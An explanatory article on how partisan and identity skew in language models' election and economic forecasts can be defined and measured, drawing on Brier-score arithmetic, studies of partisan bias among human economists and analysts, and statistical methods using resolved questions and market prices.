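# Partisan and identity skew in language models' probability forecasts

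## What is a partisan or identity skew in a forecast?

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now put probabilities on elections, wars, economic figures and company results. A skew is a systematic error in a forecaster's probabilities that favours one party, nation or group. Suppose two candidates are level in the polls, in money and in the district's voting history, so the evidence supports 50% for each, but a model gives the Democrat 55%. Nobody could tell from that one race whether the error is a skew or an ordinary misjudgement, and the forecast will even look good if the Democrat wins. But if the model overstates the Democrat's chances by about five points in race after race, it has a partisan skew.

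The favoured side can also be a country at war or the companies of one nation. Human forecasters often make such errors in favour of people or firms that share their own group. This is called in-group bias, and researchers have found it among professional analysts. A model belongs to no party or nation, so the term fits it only loosely unless a prompt assigns it an identity. Skew is a property of the forecast probabilities, so identifying it doesn't require showing that in-group bias caused it.

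### From question to probability

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments between AI systems ("bots") and skilled humans, publishes the prompt that its own bots use for yes-or-no questions. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. It then gives the question, a paragraph of background, the resolution criteria (the rules for what counts as a yes), the fine print, many paragraphs of news from a search tool, and the date. Before answering, the model must write how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. The prompt adds that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. The model's last line must be a probability between 0 and 100%. Metaculus generally runs this prompt five times for each bot and submits an aggregate of the five answers.

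More elaborate systems have the same basic structure, which *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes as a mapping from a question and a body of evidence to a probability. In that system, several agents (copies of a model that can run searches on their own) research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on the results of the last. A supervising agent then looks for points where they disagree and runs further searches to settle them, and a statistical step adjusts the final probability.

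*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a commercial system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of eight dollars. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%.

A skew can enter at several points along this path. If the search tool returns mostly articles from outlets friendly to one party, a model that takes them at face value will overestimate that party's chances. Even if the news is balanced, the model may more readily generate a story in which one side wins. Both can lead to the same final percentage, so a test that finds a skew has found it in the whole system, including the search tool. Showing that the underlying model is responsible takes a further experiment.

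### Errors with a sign

Measuring skew against real outcomes requires resolved questions, which are forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known under rules fixed in advance. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?", which has not yet resolved. Until it does, researchers can compare forecasts on it only with substitutes for the truth, such as polls or the price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome.

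The signed error of a forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Measuring partisan skew requires framing every question in the same direction, for example so that "yes" is always the result the Democrats want. A 55% forecast then has an error of −45 points if the Democrat wins and +55 points if the Democrat loses. The skew is the average error, which is +5 points over many races that really are even.

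Most published scores don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, and lower is better. An uninformed forecast of 50% scores 0.25, as Karger and colleagues note. The score is also strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its actual estimate. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated on a mixed pool of questions and still have a skew, because overstating one party's chances and understating the other's can cancel out.

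How much does a skew cost in Brier points? Let p be the probability that the evidence supports, and suppose it is the right one. The forecaster states p + b, where b is the skew. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − p − b)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is (p + b)². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − p − b)² + (1 − p)(p + b)² = p(1 − p) + b²

Multiplying out the squares gives −2bp(1 − p) in the first half and +2bp(1 − p) in the second, which cancel. This leaves p(1 − p) + b². Even a perfect forecaster incurs the p(1 − p) term, because the outcome is uncertain.

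In the even race, the 55% forecast scores 0.2025 if the Democrat wins and 0.3025 if not, for an average of 0.2525. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Five points of skew therefore worsen the average score by 0.0025, or one percent, whichever party the skew favours. If only one question in five on a test involves parties, the skew worsens the overall average by just 0.0005.

A forecaster with no lean whose probabilities miss by ten points at random in either direction gets a larger penalty, 0.01 per question. An accuracy ranking would put this forecaster below the one with the five-point skew, which is correct as a ranking of accuracy.

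A difference of 0.0025 is also small compared with the differences that leaderboards report. ForecastBench, the benchmark that Karger and colleagues introduced, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. An earlier report on it, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, equated a gap of 0.017 Brier points with about one year of progress in language models. At that rate, a five-point skew on every question sets a model back by less than two months. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, gives a 95% interval about 0.035 wide for the top system's score relative to market prices, which is fourteen times the skew's effect.

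### Opinions, skew and accuracy

A model's forecasts can be skewed independently of its political opinions, which are what people often mean when they ask whether a model is "biased". Its views on taxes, abortion or immigration are about what should happen, while a forecast is about what will happen. A party activist, for example, can want to win but expect to lose. Similarly, a model could answer every policy question like a committed Democrat and still give the Democrat in the even race 50%. Another could decline to take sides on every policy question and give the Democrat 55%, because of the news it retrieved or the commentary it learned from. A skew could even run against the model's opinions, if one side's supporters write more pessimistically about their own chances.

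There is a good deal of evidence about language models' opinions, which is a reason to look for skew in their forecasts but not evidence that the forecasts are skewed. Neutral opinions don't show that forecasts are neutral, either. Astral Codex Ten describes most AI companies as erring on the side of neutrality after some well-publicised mishaps, but training a chatbot not to say whom it would vote for may not change the probabilities it gives.

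Accuracy is separate from skew, and some of the largest known errors of model forecasters are not partisan. Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge toward 50%, so a model may give 60% where the true probability is 85%. The squared error of that forecast relative to the true probability is 0.0625, twenty-five times that of a five-point skew. Hedging lowers the favourite's probability whichever party the favourite belongs to, so over a balanced set of races it favours neither party. On a set where one party leads nearly everywhere, it would look just like a skew against that party, so testing a model on a single lopsided election can be misleading.

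Astral Codex Ten also suggests that forecasting could become the "opinion layer" of AI. A model would give the views of whatever algorithm does best on forecasting benchmarks, instead of opinions chosen by a company or a government. This is attractive because the benchmark looks neutral. The b² term is a serious difficulty for the proposal, since a forecaster with a steady lean of several points can score almost as well on such a benchmark as one without it.

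### Why a small skew can matter

A five-point skew seldom changes one person's decision on one question. The concern is that many people use the same model and so get the same error. When people follow different pundits, their errors point in many directions, and some cancel across the public. But if a thousand people relied on one model with a five-point skew toward a party, they would all expect that party to win 22 of forty even races when the evidence supports 20. Consulting each other would not help, because their forecasts would all have the same skew.

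There are two reasons to expect that kind of concentration. As Astral Codex Ten points out, AI forecasters are standardised, branded products that anyone can use and cite. People who would suspect a human forecaster of bias against a candidate may also be slower to suspect a machine, though this is only a plausible guess about psychology.

Skew is harder to detect in conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Forecasting companies already offer such questions as a feature, and the answers bear directly on how to vote. If the Democrats lose, the forecast for a Democratic victory can't be scored against an outcome, so scoring won't reveal any skew in it.

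A forecast can also pick up skew from other forecasters. Herding means moving a forecast closer to other people's forecasts than the information in them warrants. A model that herds toward a betting market will adopt any lean the market has, and a researcher who compares the model with that same market will find little lean.

### How accurate model forecasters are now

Skew in models' forecasts matters more when the models are accurate, because more people will rely on them. By late 2026 the best systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn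 from prediction platforms.

Tournament results are consistent with this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935), down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the season still running, a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. These are mostly specialised systems built around general models. In November, Alexander estimated that the general models themselves were about six months behind and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

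The ForecastBench result is the less certain of the two. Its superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison with today's models depends on a statistical adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn of 2026. Forecasters on the benchmark's market questions also see a recent market price. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasting, reports that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus tested 527 entries against those prices. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the price and none was better. Some of the apparent forecasting skill may therefore come from the market prices. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so its near-tie is harder to attribute to copying the professionals, although bots with web access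 could still look up market prices.

When a Metaculus question resolves Yes, a bot team's score against the human professionals is 100 times the natural log of the ratio of the team's probability to theirs. If bots matched the professionals except for a five-point skew on even-odds questions, they would lose about half a point per even-odds question on average. That loss is twice the gap between humans and bots this summer, but it is far too small for a tournament of this size to detect. In the spring, with 99 questions, the 95% interval around the gap was more than seven points wide.

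## What did studies of human analysts and economists find?

Researchers have found leans among economists who predict growth, credit analysts who rate companies' debt, and equity analysts who predict company earnings. These studies can detect leans that a single forecasting tournament would miss, because they use thousands of forecasts made over decades by people whose party or gender the researchers can look up.

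### Separating identity from information

At the big rating agencies, 59% of the analysts who cover energy companies are Republicans. If they are unusually optimistic about those companies under a Republican president, they may be right, because Republican policies may be good for oil. Researchers therefore compare people who judge the same company, or the same economic figure, at the same time, so that differences between companies can't explain any difference in forecasts by party.

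Lasting differences between the people still could be. Republicans might be gloomier by temperament, for instance. But temperament doesn't change on inauguration day, and partisan alignment does. A forecaster is aligned when their own party holds the presidency, so each time the White House changes party, the aligned forecasters become misaligned and the misaligned become aligned. (Some studies use the party of the company's chief executive instead.) The quantity of interest is

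(R − D under a Republican president) − (R − D under a Democratic president)

where R and D are the average forecasts of Republicans and Democrats. Any fixed difference between the two groups appears in both brackets and cancels. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It measures disagreement, and only a comparison with outcomes can show which side was wrong.

### Economists' growth forecasts

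Many surveys of economists are anonymous, but the Wall Street Journal publishes its respondents' names. Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked those names up in donation records, voter registers and lists of political appointments. Of the 233 people who answered the survey between 1986 and 2023, they could place 55 with the Democrats and 56 with the Republicans. The two groups' average forecasts of GDP growth two quarters ahead were, in percent:

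| | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters | Gap (R − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Democratic presidents | 2.60 | 2.64 | 0.04 |
| Under Republican presidents | 2.68 | 3.11 | 0.44 |

The difference-in-differences is 0.40 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. No single president accounts for it, since leaving out each administration in turn gives estimates between 0.37 and 0.50. In a later version of the study, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) put the gap at 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is 10 to 15% of average growth according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025).

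The Republicans' forecasts rose by almost half a point when their own party held the presidency, while the Democrats' forecasts hardly depended on who was in office.

The Republicans' extra optimism also went with larger errors. Under Republican presidents, their average forecast missed by 3.16 points, against 2.96 for the Democrats' average. Under Democratic presidents, the figures were 1.39 and 1.33. But all four recessions in the period began under Republican presidents, so anyone who was more optimistic in those years, for whatever reason, was likely to do worse. The record therefore shows that Republican optimism made forecasts less accurate in these decades, but is weaker evidence that it would do so in the next few.

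The same economists showed no clear partisan gap on other figures. The estimated gap was −0.01 points for unemployment, −0.01 for the ten-year interest rate, and −0.05 for the Federal Reserve's short-term rate. For inflation it was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.12, so a gap of 0.3 points can't be ruled out. Republicans did forecast higher inflation than Democrats when inflation rose under President Biden. The evidence against a partisan gap is therefore stronger for unemployment than for inflation.

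Why would politics affect growth forecasts in particular? Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert explain it with a model in which a forecaster combines noisy data with a prior belief that depends on politics. In its simplest form,

forecast = w × data + (1 − w) × prior

where w is larger when the data are more reliable. Two forecasters who see the same data then differ by (1 − w) times the difference between their priors. Suppose a Republican's prior for growth is one point above a Democrat's. If the data get a weight of 0.6, the forecasts differ by 0.4 points. If they get 0.95, the difference is 0.05. GDP is harder to predict than unemployment or interest rates, so the prior counts for more.

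The partisan difference seems to come from prior beliefs about taxes. Lakdawala (2025) describes using Google search data to find the periods when tax cuts were in the news, and Republican forecasters became more optimistic in exactly those periods. On this account, their optimism reflects a belief about the effects of tax cuts that is more common among Republicans, rather than support for a president.

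Ordinary households show a similar contrast. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, a study of surveys around twelve US presidential elections, reports that partisans' expectations for the national economy reverse sharply when the presidency changes parties, while their expectations for their own finances don't. This fits the same model, because people know much more about their own pay than about the national economy.

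### Credit ratings

In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2018) matched 557 analysts at Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's to voter registers and followed their ratings of 1,984 American companies from 2000 to 2018. Two or more agencies often rate the same company, so a Democrat at one and a Republican at another may judge the same debt in the same quarter.

Ratings move in notches, such as from A to A−. Analysts who were misaligned with the president lowered ratings by 0.0134 notches more per quarter than aligned analysts did, which is 11.4% of the average size of a quarterly change. Over a four-year term, the difference adds up to 0.21 notches, or about one extra one-notch downgrade for every five companies.

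As with the economists, the gap comes from Republican presidencies. When a Republican was president, Democratic analysts lowered ratings by 0.0268 notches more per quarter than Republican analysts did, and the difference was close to zero when a Democrat was president. The two studies cover many of the same years and the same few presidents, so the asymmetry could have as much to do with George W. Bush and Donald Trump as with any tendency of Republican forecasters to be more partisan.

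The 2016 election gives the cleanest comparison because its result was a surprise. Democratic and Republican analysts changed ratings in much the same way before the election, but in November 2016 Democrats lowered them by 0.034 notches more than Republicans did. Neither the analysts' party nor the companies' accounts can have changed much in that month. Kempf and Tsoutsoura also found no effect of alignment for companies that depend little on the business cycle, which suggests that the analysts disagreed about the economy rather than about the companies themselves.

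These comparisons show that party affects ratings, but not whose ratings were more accurate. Investors made no allowance for the difference, and share prices fell about as much after a misaligned analyst's downgrade as after an aligned one's.

### Company earnings and the chief executive's party

Equity analysts forecast a company's earnings per share, which the company later reports, so their errors are easy to check. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* (Duchin and Lee, 2026) compared the party of 813 Democratic and 701 Republican analysts over three decades with the party of the chief executives whose companies they covered. Analysts whose party differed from the chief executive's gave forecasts 9–10% lower, relative to the median forecast for the same company and year.

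Two further tests link the gap to the current executive. When a company appointed a new executive, analysts who were now misaligned cut their forecasts by 27–28% relative to those who were now aligned. The previous executive's party had no detectable effect.

The ten percent figure probably overstates the gap at a typical company. If analysts expect a company to earn one cent a share, a disagreement of one cent counts as 100%, so a few companies with earnings near zero can strongly affect the average. Duchin and Lee also measured the gap in standard deviations of analysts' forecasts for the company, which avoids most of this problem, and found a gap of about 0.04. Comparing the same analyst's forecasts for different companies gave a gap of 0.024 to 0.032 standard deviations. A real but very small difference would fit all of these numbers.

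They also report that misaligned analysts' errors were 12–15% larger. This result is much less secure, because it is significant only at the 10% level and loses significance in the within-analyst comparison when the sample is limited to Democrats and Republicans. The units are also unclear, because the paper divides the error by the median forecast in one place and by the standard deviation of forecasts in another. A coefficient of 0.15 does not by itself mean that errors are 15% larger under either definition.

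They also report that party accounts for about a third of the disagreement among analysts of the same company. Chance alone could produce a share that large, because each company has few analysts in the data. Randomly splitting four analysts into two groups would, on average, "explain" a third of the variation.

The proposed mechanism is especially relevant to readers of text, such as language models. Duchin and Lee used ChatGPT to classify sentences from earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Executives whose party was out of power were gloomier about both their own company and the economy. Duchin and Lee illustrate how this could affect forecasts with a Democratic executive and a Republican analyst under a Republican president. The executive says that the company is struggling and the economy is weak. The analyst thinks the economy is fine, so he attributes the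 company's trouble to the company itself and lowers his forecast. He doesn't need to know how the executive votes to reach this conclusion.

As predicted, misaligned analysts in the regressions reacted more strongly to bad news about the company and less strongly to bad news about the economy, though both results are again significant only at the 10% level. The tone of the calls can't be the whole explanation, because misaligned analysts' forecasts were still about 9% lower on a call of average tone.

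*Discussion of Forecasting in a Polarized World* (Jiang, 2026) offers two other possible mechanisms. Analysts may distrust executives from the other party, in which case the gap should be larger for executives whose politics are public. Or they may expect the government to favour companies run by its supporters, and the gap should then reverse when the other party wins the presidency. Both mechanisms can be tested with the same data.

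### Gender, ethnicity and names

In-group bias among analysts extends beyond politics to gender. In a 2016 draft of *In-Group Bias in Financial Markets*, Jannati, Kumar and colleagues studied earnings forecasts made from 1992 to 2013 by 7,935 analysts of known gender, 16% of them women. Male analysts gave lower forecasts for companies run by women than for companies run by men. Because most analysts are men, the average forecast for companies run by women was too low, and those companies' earnings tended to exceed it.

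The published version of *In-Group Bias in Financial Markets* reports that analysts are more optimistic and less accurate about companies whose chief executive shares their gender. The bias is stronger among men and weaker among analysts who have more contact with people outside their own group. Grouping people by ethnicity or by similar names gives similar results.

In the draft, Jannati and colleagues also found that Republican analysts gave lower forecasts for companies run by Democrats. They could identify only 87 Democratic chief executives from donations, however, and the published abstract doesn't mention the result. Duchin and Lee used voter registers instead and had 1,566.

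### Cautious Republicans

A study by the finance professor Alok Kumar and co-authors seems to contradict the other findings. It compared equity analysts by their political donations, using data from 1993 to 2009. According to the summary in IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2010), Republican donors were less optimistic than Democratic ones, strayed less often from the consensus, and made errors that were 6 to 12% smaller on average.

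Republicans can be both the more accurate equity analysts and the less accurate growth forecasters because the two studies measure different things. Kumar and co-authors describe a lasting difference in style, averaged over Democratic and Republican presidents. The growth study's difference-in-differences cancels that lasting difference and measures only what changes with the president. A person can be cautious in general and still become less cautious when their own party is in office. Caution about every company also isn't a partisan skew, because it favours neither side. A study that only compared the two parties' average errors could easily confuse general caution with partisan skew.

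### Private access and selection

Better information can't easily explain why same-gender analysts are more optimistic, because they are also less accurate. Executives may speak more openly to people like themselves, but an analyst who hears good news early should have a forecast that is both higher and more accurate. Better access doesn't explain the credit ratings either, because an election doesn't give analysts new contacts at the companies they rate.

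Duchin and Lee's result is more vulnerable to this objection. In their data, misaligned analysts are less accurate, as one would expect if executives confided in their political allies. The tests around changes of chief executive don't rule this out, because a new executive has different friends as well as different politics.

Selection is another worry, because analysts don't choose their companies or employers at random. Duchin and Lee found that analysts whose party was in the minority at their brokerage were 2.6 percentage points more likely to leave the following year, on top of a departure rate of about 11%. About 70% of those who left joined a brokerage where their party was in the majority. Comparing forecasts for the same company removes the effect of which companies each analyst covers, and the researchers also adjust for differences between employers.

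Jiang points out that these adjustments can't remove the distance between a particular analyst and a particular executive. People of different parties also tend to differ in age, religion and region, so an apparent political gap may be a wider gap in identity. Studies that use changes of president are less exposed to this problem, because an election doesn't change anyone's age group or religion. Such traits would matter only if they made people respond differently to Democratic and Republican presidents. Kempf and Tsoutsoura allowed for this with ethnicity, gender and age, and their estimate stayed about the same.

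The studies may still overstate how much partisanship skews forecasts across the professions as a whole. They include only people with a public record of their politics, and Kempf and Tsoutsoura found a stronger effect among analysts who vote often. Economists and analysts who never register or donate probably care less about politics, so their forecasts may be less skewed.

### What would have to be true of a language model

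A language model has no party registration, career or friends. Some of the human findings depend on such things and others don't.

The growth result could carry over to language models fairly easily. It requires a belief that one party's policies are better for growth, and data uncertain enough for that belief to affect the forecast. A model could pick up the belief from its training text. Its growth forecasts would then shift with the party in office even when the economic data were the same, and the shift would be larger for GDP than for interest rates. A shift alone wouldn't prove error, since the two parties' policies do differ. But a model that imitated the Democratic economists in the Wall Street Journal survey would show almost no shift, because their forecasts barely changed with the president.

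For the credit-rating result to apply to language models, a model would have to revise its assessment of the economy in a partisan direction when a new president takes office. Much of a model's information stops at the date its training data end, so it would often have to get the new president's identity from the prompt or a search, and then give that fact more weight than the company's accounts.

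Duchin and Lee's mechanism requires only that a model have a settled view of how the economy is doing and interpret an executive's remarks in light of it, so it can operate without party loyalty or knowledge of anyone's party. If models do this, deleting names and party labels from a transcript won't prevent it.

The gender result can't apply to a model in its original form, because a model has no gender. But a model that learned from analysts' reports would have learned mostly from men, so it could underrate companies run by women without having an in-group of its own. It would do so for every user, whereas a company's human analysts include at least some women. Private access to executives couldn't explain the model's bias, because executives don't meet privately with models.

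Language models would share the caution Kumar found among Republican analysts only if training that made a model more politically conservative also kept its forecasts closer to the consensus. Nothing in the human data explains why it would.

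## How is skew measured on questions that have resolved?

Calibration can miss a partisan skew completely. Suppose a model forecasts 55% on each of 200 questions about whether a candidate will win. Half the questions are about candidates of the party it favours, whose true chance is 50%. The other half are about candidates of the other party, whose true chance is 60%. About 50 candidates from the first group and 60 from the second will win, which is 55% of the total. The model therefore looks perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts are five points too high for the party it favours and five points too low for the other.

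Errors cancel like this in real data too. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes using 353 million trades on two prediction-market exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. One to three hours before trading closed, Kalshi's political prices looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, but pooling them hid two opposite errors. Prices on Electoral College questions were much too close to 50%, while those on a small group of contracts about the Biden administration were too far from it.

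### Regressing error on political charge

The direct method gives each question a political charge, a number that represents how strongly, and in which direction, left-leaning and right-leaning forecasters disagree about it. "Will a Democrat win this Senate seat?" has a positive charge if left-leaning forecasters tend to give it higher probabilities than right-leaning forecasters do. "Will inflation rise under the Trump administration?" probably has a positive charge too, even though it isn't about an election. "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow?" has a charge of zero.

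In the simplest coding, every question gets +1, −1 or 0. The analyst then fits a line to the signed errors:

signed error = a + s × charge + luck

Here s is the skew toward the left, and a is the tendency to overstate the chance of "yes" whatever the subject. Suppose a model's errors average +17 points on questions with a charge of +1 and +7 points on questions with a charge of −1. Then a is 12 points, halfway between the two, and s is 5 points, half the difference.

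The term a is included because models do have this tendency. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models and computed the models' signed errors. All three overstated the chance of "yes": GPT-4o by 12 points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14.

A tendency of that size can easily look like partisanship. Suppose a model overstates "yes" by 12 points and has no partisan skew, and it answers 100 questions, 80 asking whether a Democrat will win and 20 asking whether a Republican will. It will overstate the Democrats' chances by 12 points in 80 races and understate them by 12 in the other 20, for an average of 7.2 points in the Democrats' favour. If all 100 questions asked about Democrats, no analysis could separate the tendency to overstate "yes" from partisan skew. The questions should therefore ask about both parties, and the analyst should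 then express all the errors as errors in one party's chances.

Coding the charge by hand is easy for elections but hard for questions about tariffs or court rulings. Coding mistakes make the skew look smaller than it is. If the analyst gives a quarter of the charged questions the wrong sign, a five-point skew will appear to be about 2.5 points.

### Learning the charge from past errors

Researchers can also infer a question's political charge from forecasters' errors, without coding the questions. The technique comes from human forecasting. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, collected probabilities from five hundred forecasters on three hundred geopolitical questions. At the same time, it ran a public competition that offered $250,000 for a way of combining the forecasts that was at least 20% more accurate than its own. A winning entrant credits part of the result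 to a correction for political bias and has since proposed using the same correction on language models.

The proposal treats the error of forecaster i on question j as a product:

error = Cⱼ × Bᵢ

where Cⱼ is the question's political charge and Bᵢ is the forecaster's skew. (Each can also be a list of several numbers, to allow for more than one political divide.) The analyst puts past errors in a grid with a row for each forecaster and a column for each question. Matrix factorisation then finds one number per row and one number per column whose products come as close as possible to the grid. Once the analyst knows a forecaster's skew, the last step is to subtract Cⱼ × Bᵢ from that forecaster's probabilities, including those on questions that haven't resolved yet.

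Consider three forecasters and three questions:

| | Will inflation rise under Trump? | Will the Republican win this seat? | Will it rain in Paris? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning forecaster | 58% | 32% | 30% |
| Language model | 55% | 35% | 30% |
| Right-leaning forecaster | 46% | 44% | 30% |
| Outcome | Yes | No | No |

The three forecasters' errors on inflation are −42, −45 and −54 points. Most of each error is luck, since inflation did rise and nobody could have been sure it would. The luck is the same for all three, so subtracting their average error, −47, removes it and leaves +5, +2 and −7. The same step leaves −5, −2 and +7 on the Senate seat and zeros on the rain. Multiplying each forecaster's skew (+5, +2 or −7) by each question's charge (+1 for inflation, −1 for the Senate seat, 0 for the rain) gives all nine remainders.

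A new question's charge can also be estimated before the question resolves, from the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning forecasters. That gap was 12 points on the questions with full charge. If it is 6 points on a new question, the charge is about half as large, and the model's correction is one point instead of two.

The method's weakness is that it measures each forecaster against the others. Suppose the evidence really supported 50% on inflation, 40% on the Senate seat and 30% on rain. Then the true skews are +8, +5 and −4. The method got the differences between the forecasters right but put every skew three points too low, because the group's average skew is three points. It would correct the model's inflation forecast from 55% to 53%, when the evidence supported 50%. The grid could not have revealed this, because when the whole group overstates one side's chances, its errors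 on a given question look just like those of an even-handed group with bad luck.

This is a particular problem for a group made up only of language models. Spiro found that the errors of three models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the models act as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation is high partly because all three forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. Three flawless forecasters would give identical probabilities, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. The correlation therefore can't show whether the models share a skew, but it does show that comparing one model with another is a poor way to look for a skew.

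Measuring the group's average skew requires outcomes. Over enough charged questions, luck averages out, and a skew shared by the whole group will show up in the regression on charge.

### Who picks the questions, and who publishes the figures?

Critics of the IARPA winner's proposal raised two objections that apply to any test based on outcomes. One concerns the official figures used to resolve questions. The question about inflation under the Trump administration would most naturally resolve on that administration's own figures, and it has dismissed labour statisticians after they published numbers it disliked. A forecaster who expects Trump to raise inflation probably also expects the administration to tamper with the statistics. These expectations push the forecast in opposite directions, so the forecaster's bias may not show.

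The proposal's author replied that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. If they nearly do, left-leaning and right-leaning forecasters will give similar answers, the question's charge will be close to zero, and the test will just need more questions. That is a good answer when the charge is derived from forecasters' disagreements, but it doesn't help an analyst who has coded the question +1 by hand. It also doesn't address the case where someone does alter the figures, because then forecasters who were right about inflation will look skewed.

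The other objection is that people with a political stake will try to control which questions enter the test. Someone who likes that a model exaggerates a policy's harm will resist any question that measures that harm. The author replied that a test needn't ask about an issue directly. For example, people's biases about the war in Ukraine correlate strongly with their biases about American domestic politics, so a test that left out Ukraine could still detect a bias about it. A critic responded that partisans would then have a reason to work together to attack whole clusters of related questions. The author's answer also holds only if models' errors follow the same left–right pattern as people's. A model that had learned a bias about Ukraine from its news sources, but had none about domestic politics, would pass a test that left out Ukraine.

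Mistakes in resolving questions can also create false skew. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially, and that an automated system for resolving generated questions made errors on 1 to 5% of them. A wrong resolution changes a question's signed error by 100 percentage points, so if 2% of questions are resolved wrongly, always in the same party's favor, the result is a false skew of two points.

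### How many outcomes does it take?

The outcome of a near-even question is very noisy. A forecast of 50% is always wrong by 50 points in one direction or the other, so the standard deviation of the signed error is about 50 points, and a five-point skew is one tenth of that. Analysts usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent outcomes they need is then

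n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ skew)²

For a five-point skew, this gives 7.84 × 100 = 784 outcomes. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the skew, so it is 196 for a ten-point skew and 4,900 for a two-point skew.

Few tests include many resolved political questions. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, started with about 10,000 questions from prediction platforms, removed the trivial ones, balanced the topics, and tested each model on 150, including 25 about politics. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. About half had resolved after the models' training data ended, and 64 of those were political. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of ForecastBench in which 335 of 6,402 questions are about politics and governance. The researchers built these collections to measure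 accuracy. The table gives the smallest skew that each could reliably detect if all its political questions were independent and had probabilities near 50%.

| Political questions | Smallest detectable skew |
|---|---|
| 25 (Karkar and Chopra) | 28 points |
| 64 (Li and colleagues) | 17.5 points |
| 335 (ForecastBench) | 7.6 points |
| 784 | 5 points |

A finding of "no significant skew" on 64 questions is therefore compatible with a lean large enough to mislead readers. Even all 435 House seats would be too few to detect a five-point skew if all were toss-ups, and most are safe. Economic figures accumulate even more slowly. At one yes-or-no question per quarter, collecting the 784 outcomes needed to detect a skew of that size would take 196 years. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which examines language models that read central-bank statements, notes that comparing forecast accuracy requires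 more data than a macroeconomic series provides.

Asking the same questions more often doesn't add independent observations. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected about 93,000 predictions about the war in Ukraine, but these concerned only 111 prediction markets, so they treated each market as one observation.

### Market prices as a shortcut

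Only three of the 65 markets about territory in that study resolved Yes, so Khandoga and colleagues measured the models mainly against market prices. This method replaces the outcome in the signed error with the price, which removes most of the luck. If a model's forecasts differ from prices with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 50, the required number of questions falls from 784 to 32.

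This saves a great deal, but the test now measures the model's skew minus the market's. If both lean five points toward the Democrats, the test will show no skew. If only the market does, a model with no skew will appear to lean five points toward the Republicans. On territory in Ukraine, for example, Polymarket's prices were off by 3.5 points in Russia's favour.

Political prices also have a particular kind of error. Le describes it with the equation

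log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

Prices are well calibrated when a is 0 and b is 1. When b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply. For political questions on Kalshi, b was 1.83 between two days and a month before the market closed. A price of 70 cents, usually read as 70%, corresponds to odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 1.83 gives 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%.

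A model that correctly gave this favourite 83% would appear to overestimate its chances by 13 points. These errors cancel if the test has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican favourites. But if most of the favourites are Democrats, a model with better probabilities than the market will appear to lean toward the Democrats. An easy precaution is to check that the two parties have similar numbers of favourites at similar prices.

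Correcting the prices first is harder, because the right correction depends on the subject. Le estimates that an event priced at 75 cents has a true probability of 89% in politics and 69% in weather. By Le's measure of calibration error, political prices on Kalshi were off by 11.7 points on average, and no other subject exceeded 2.2. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that the errors also change with the time left before the event, and that a single calibration curve for all markets can hide this.

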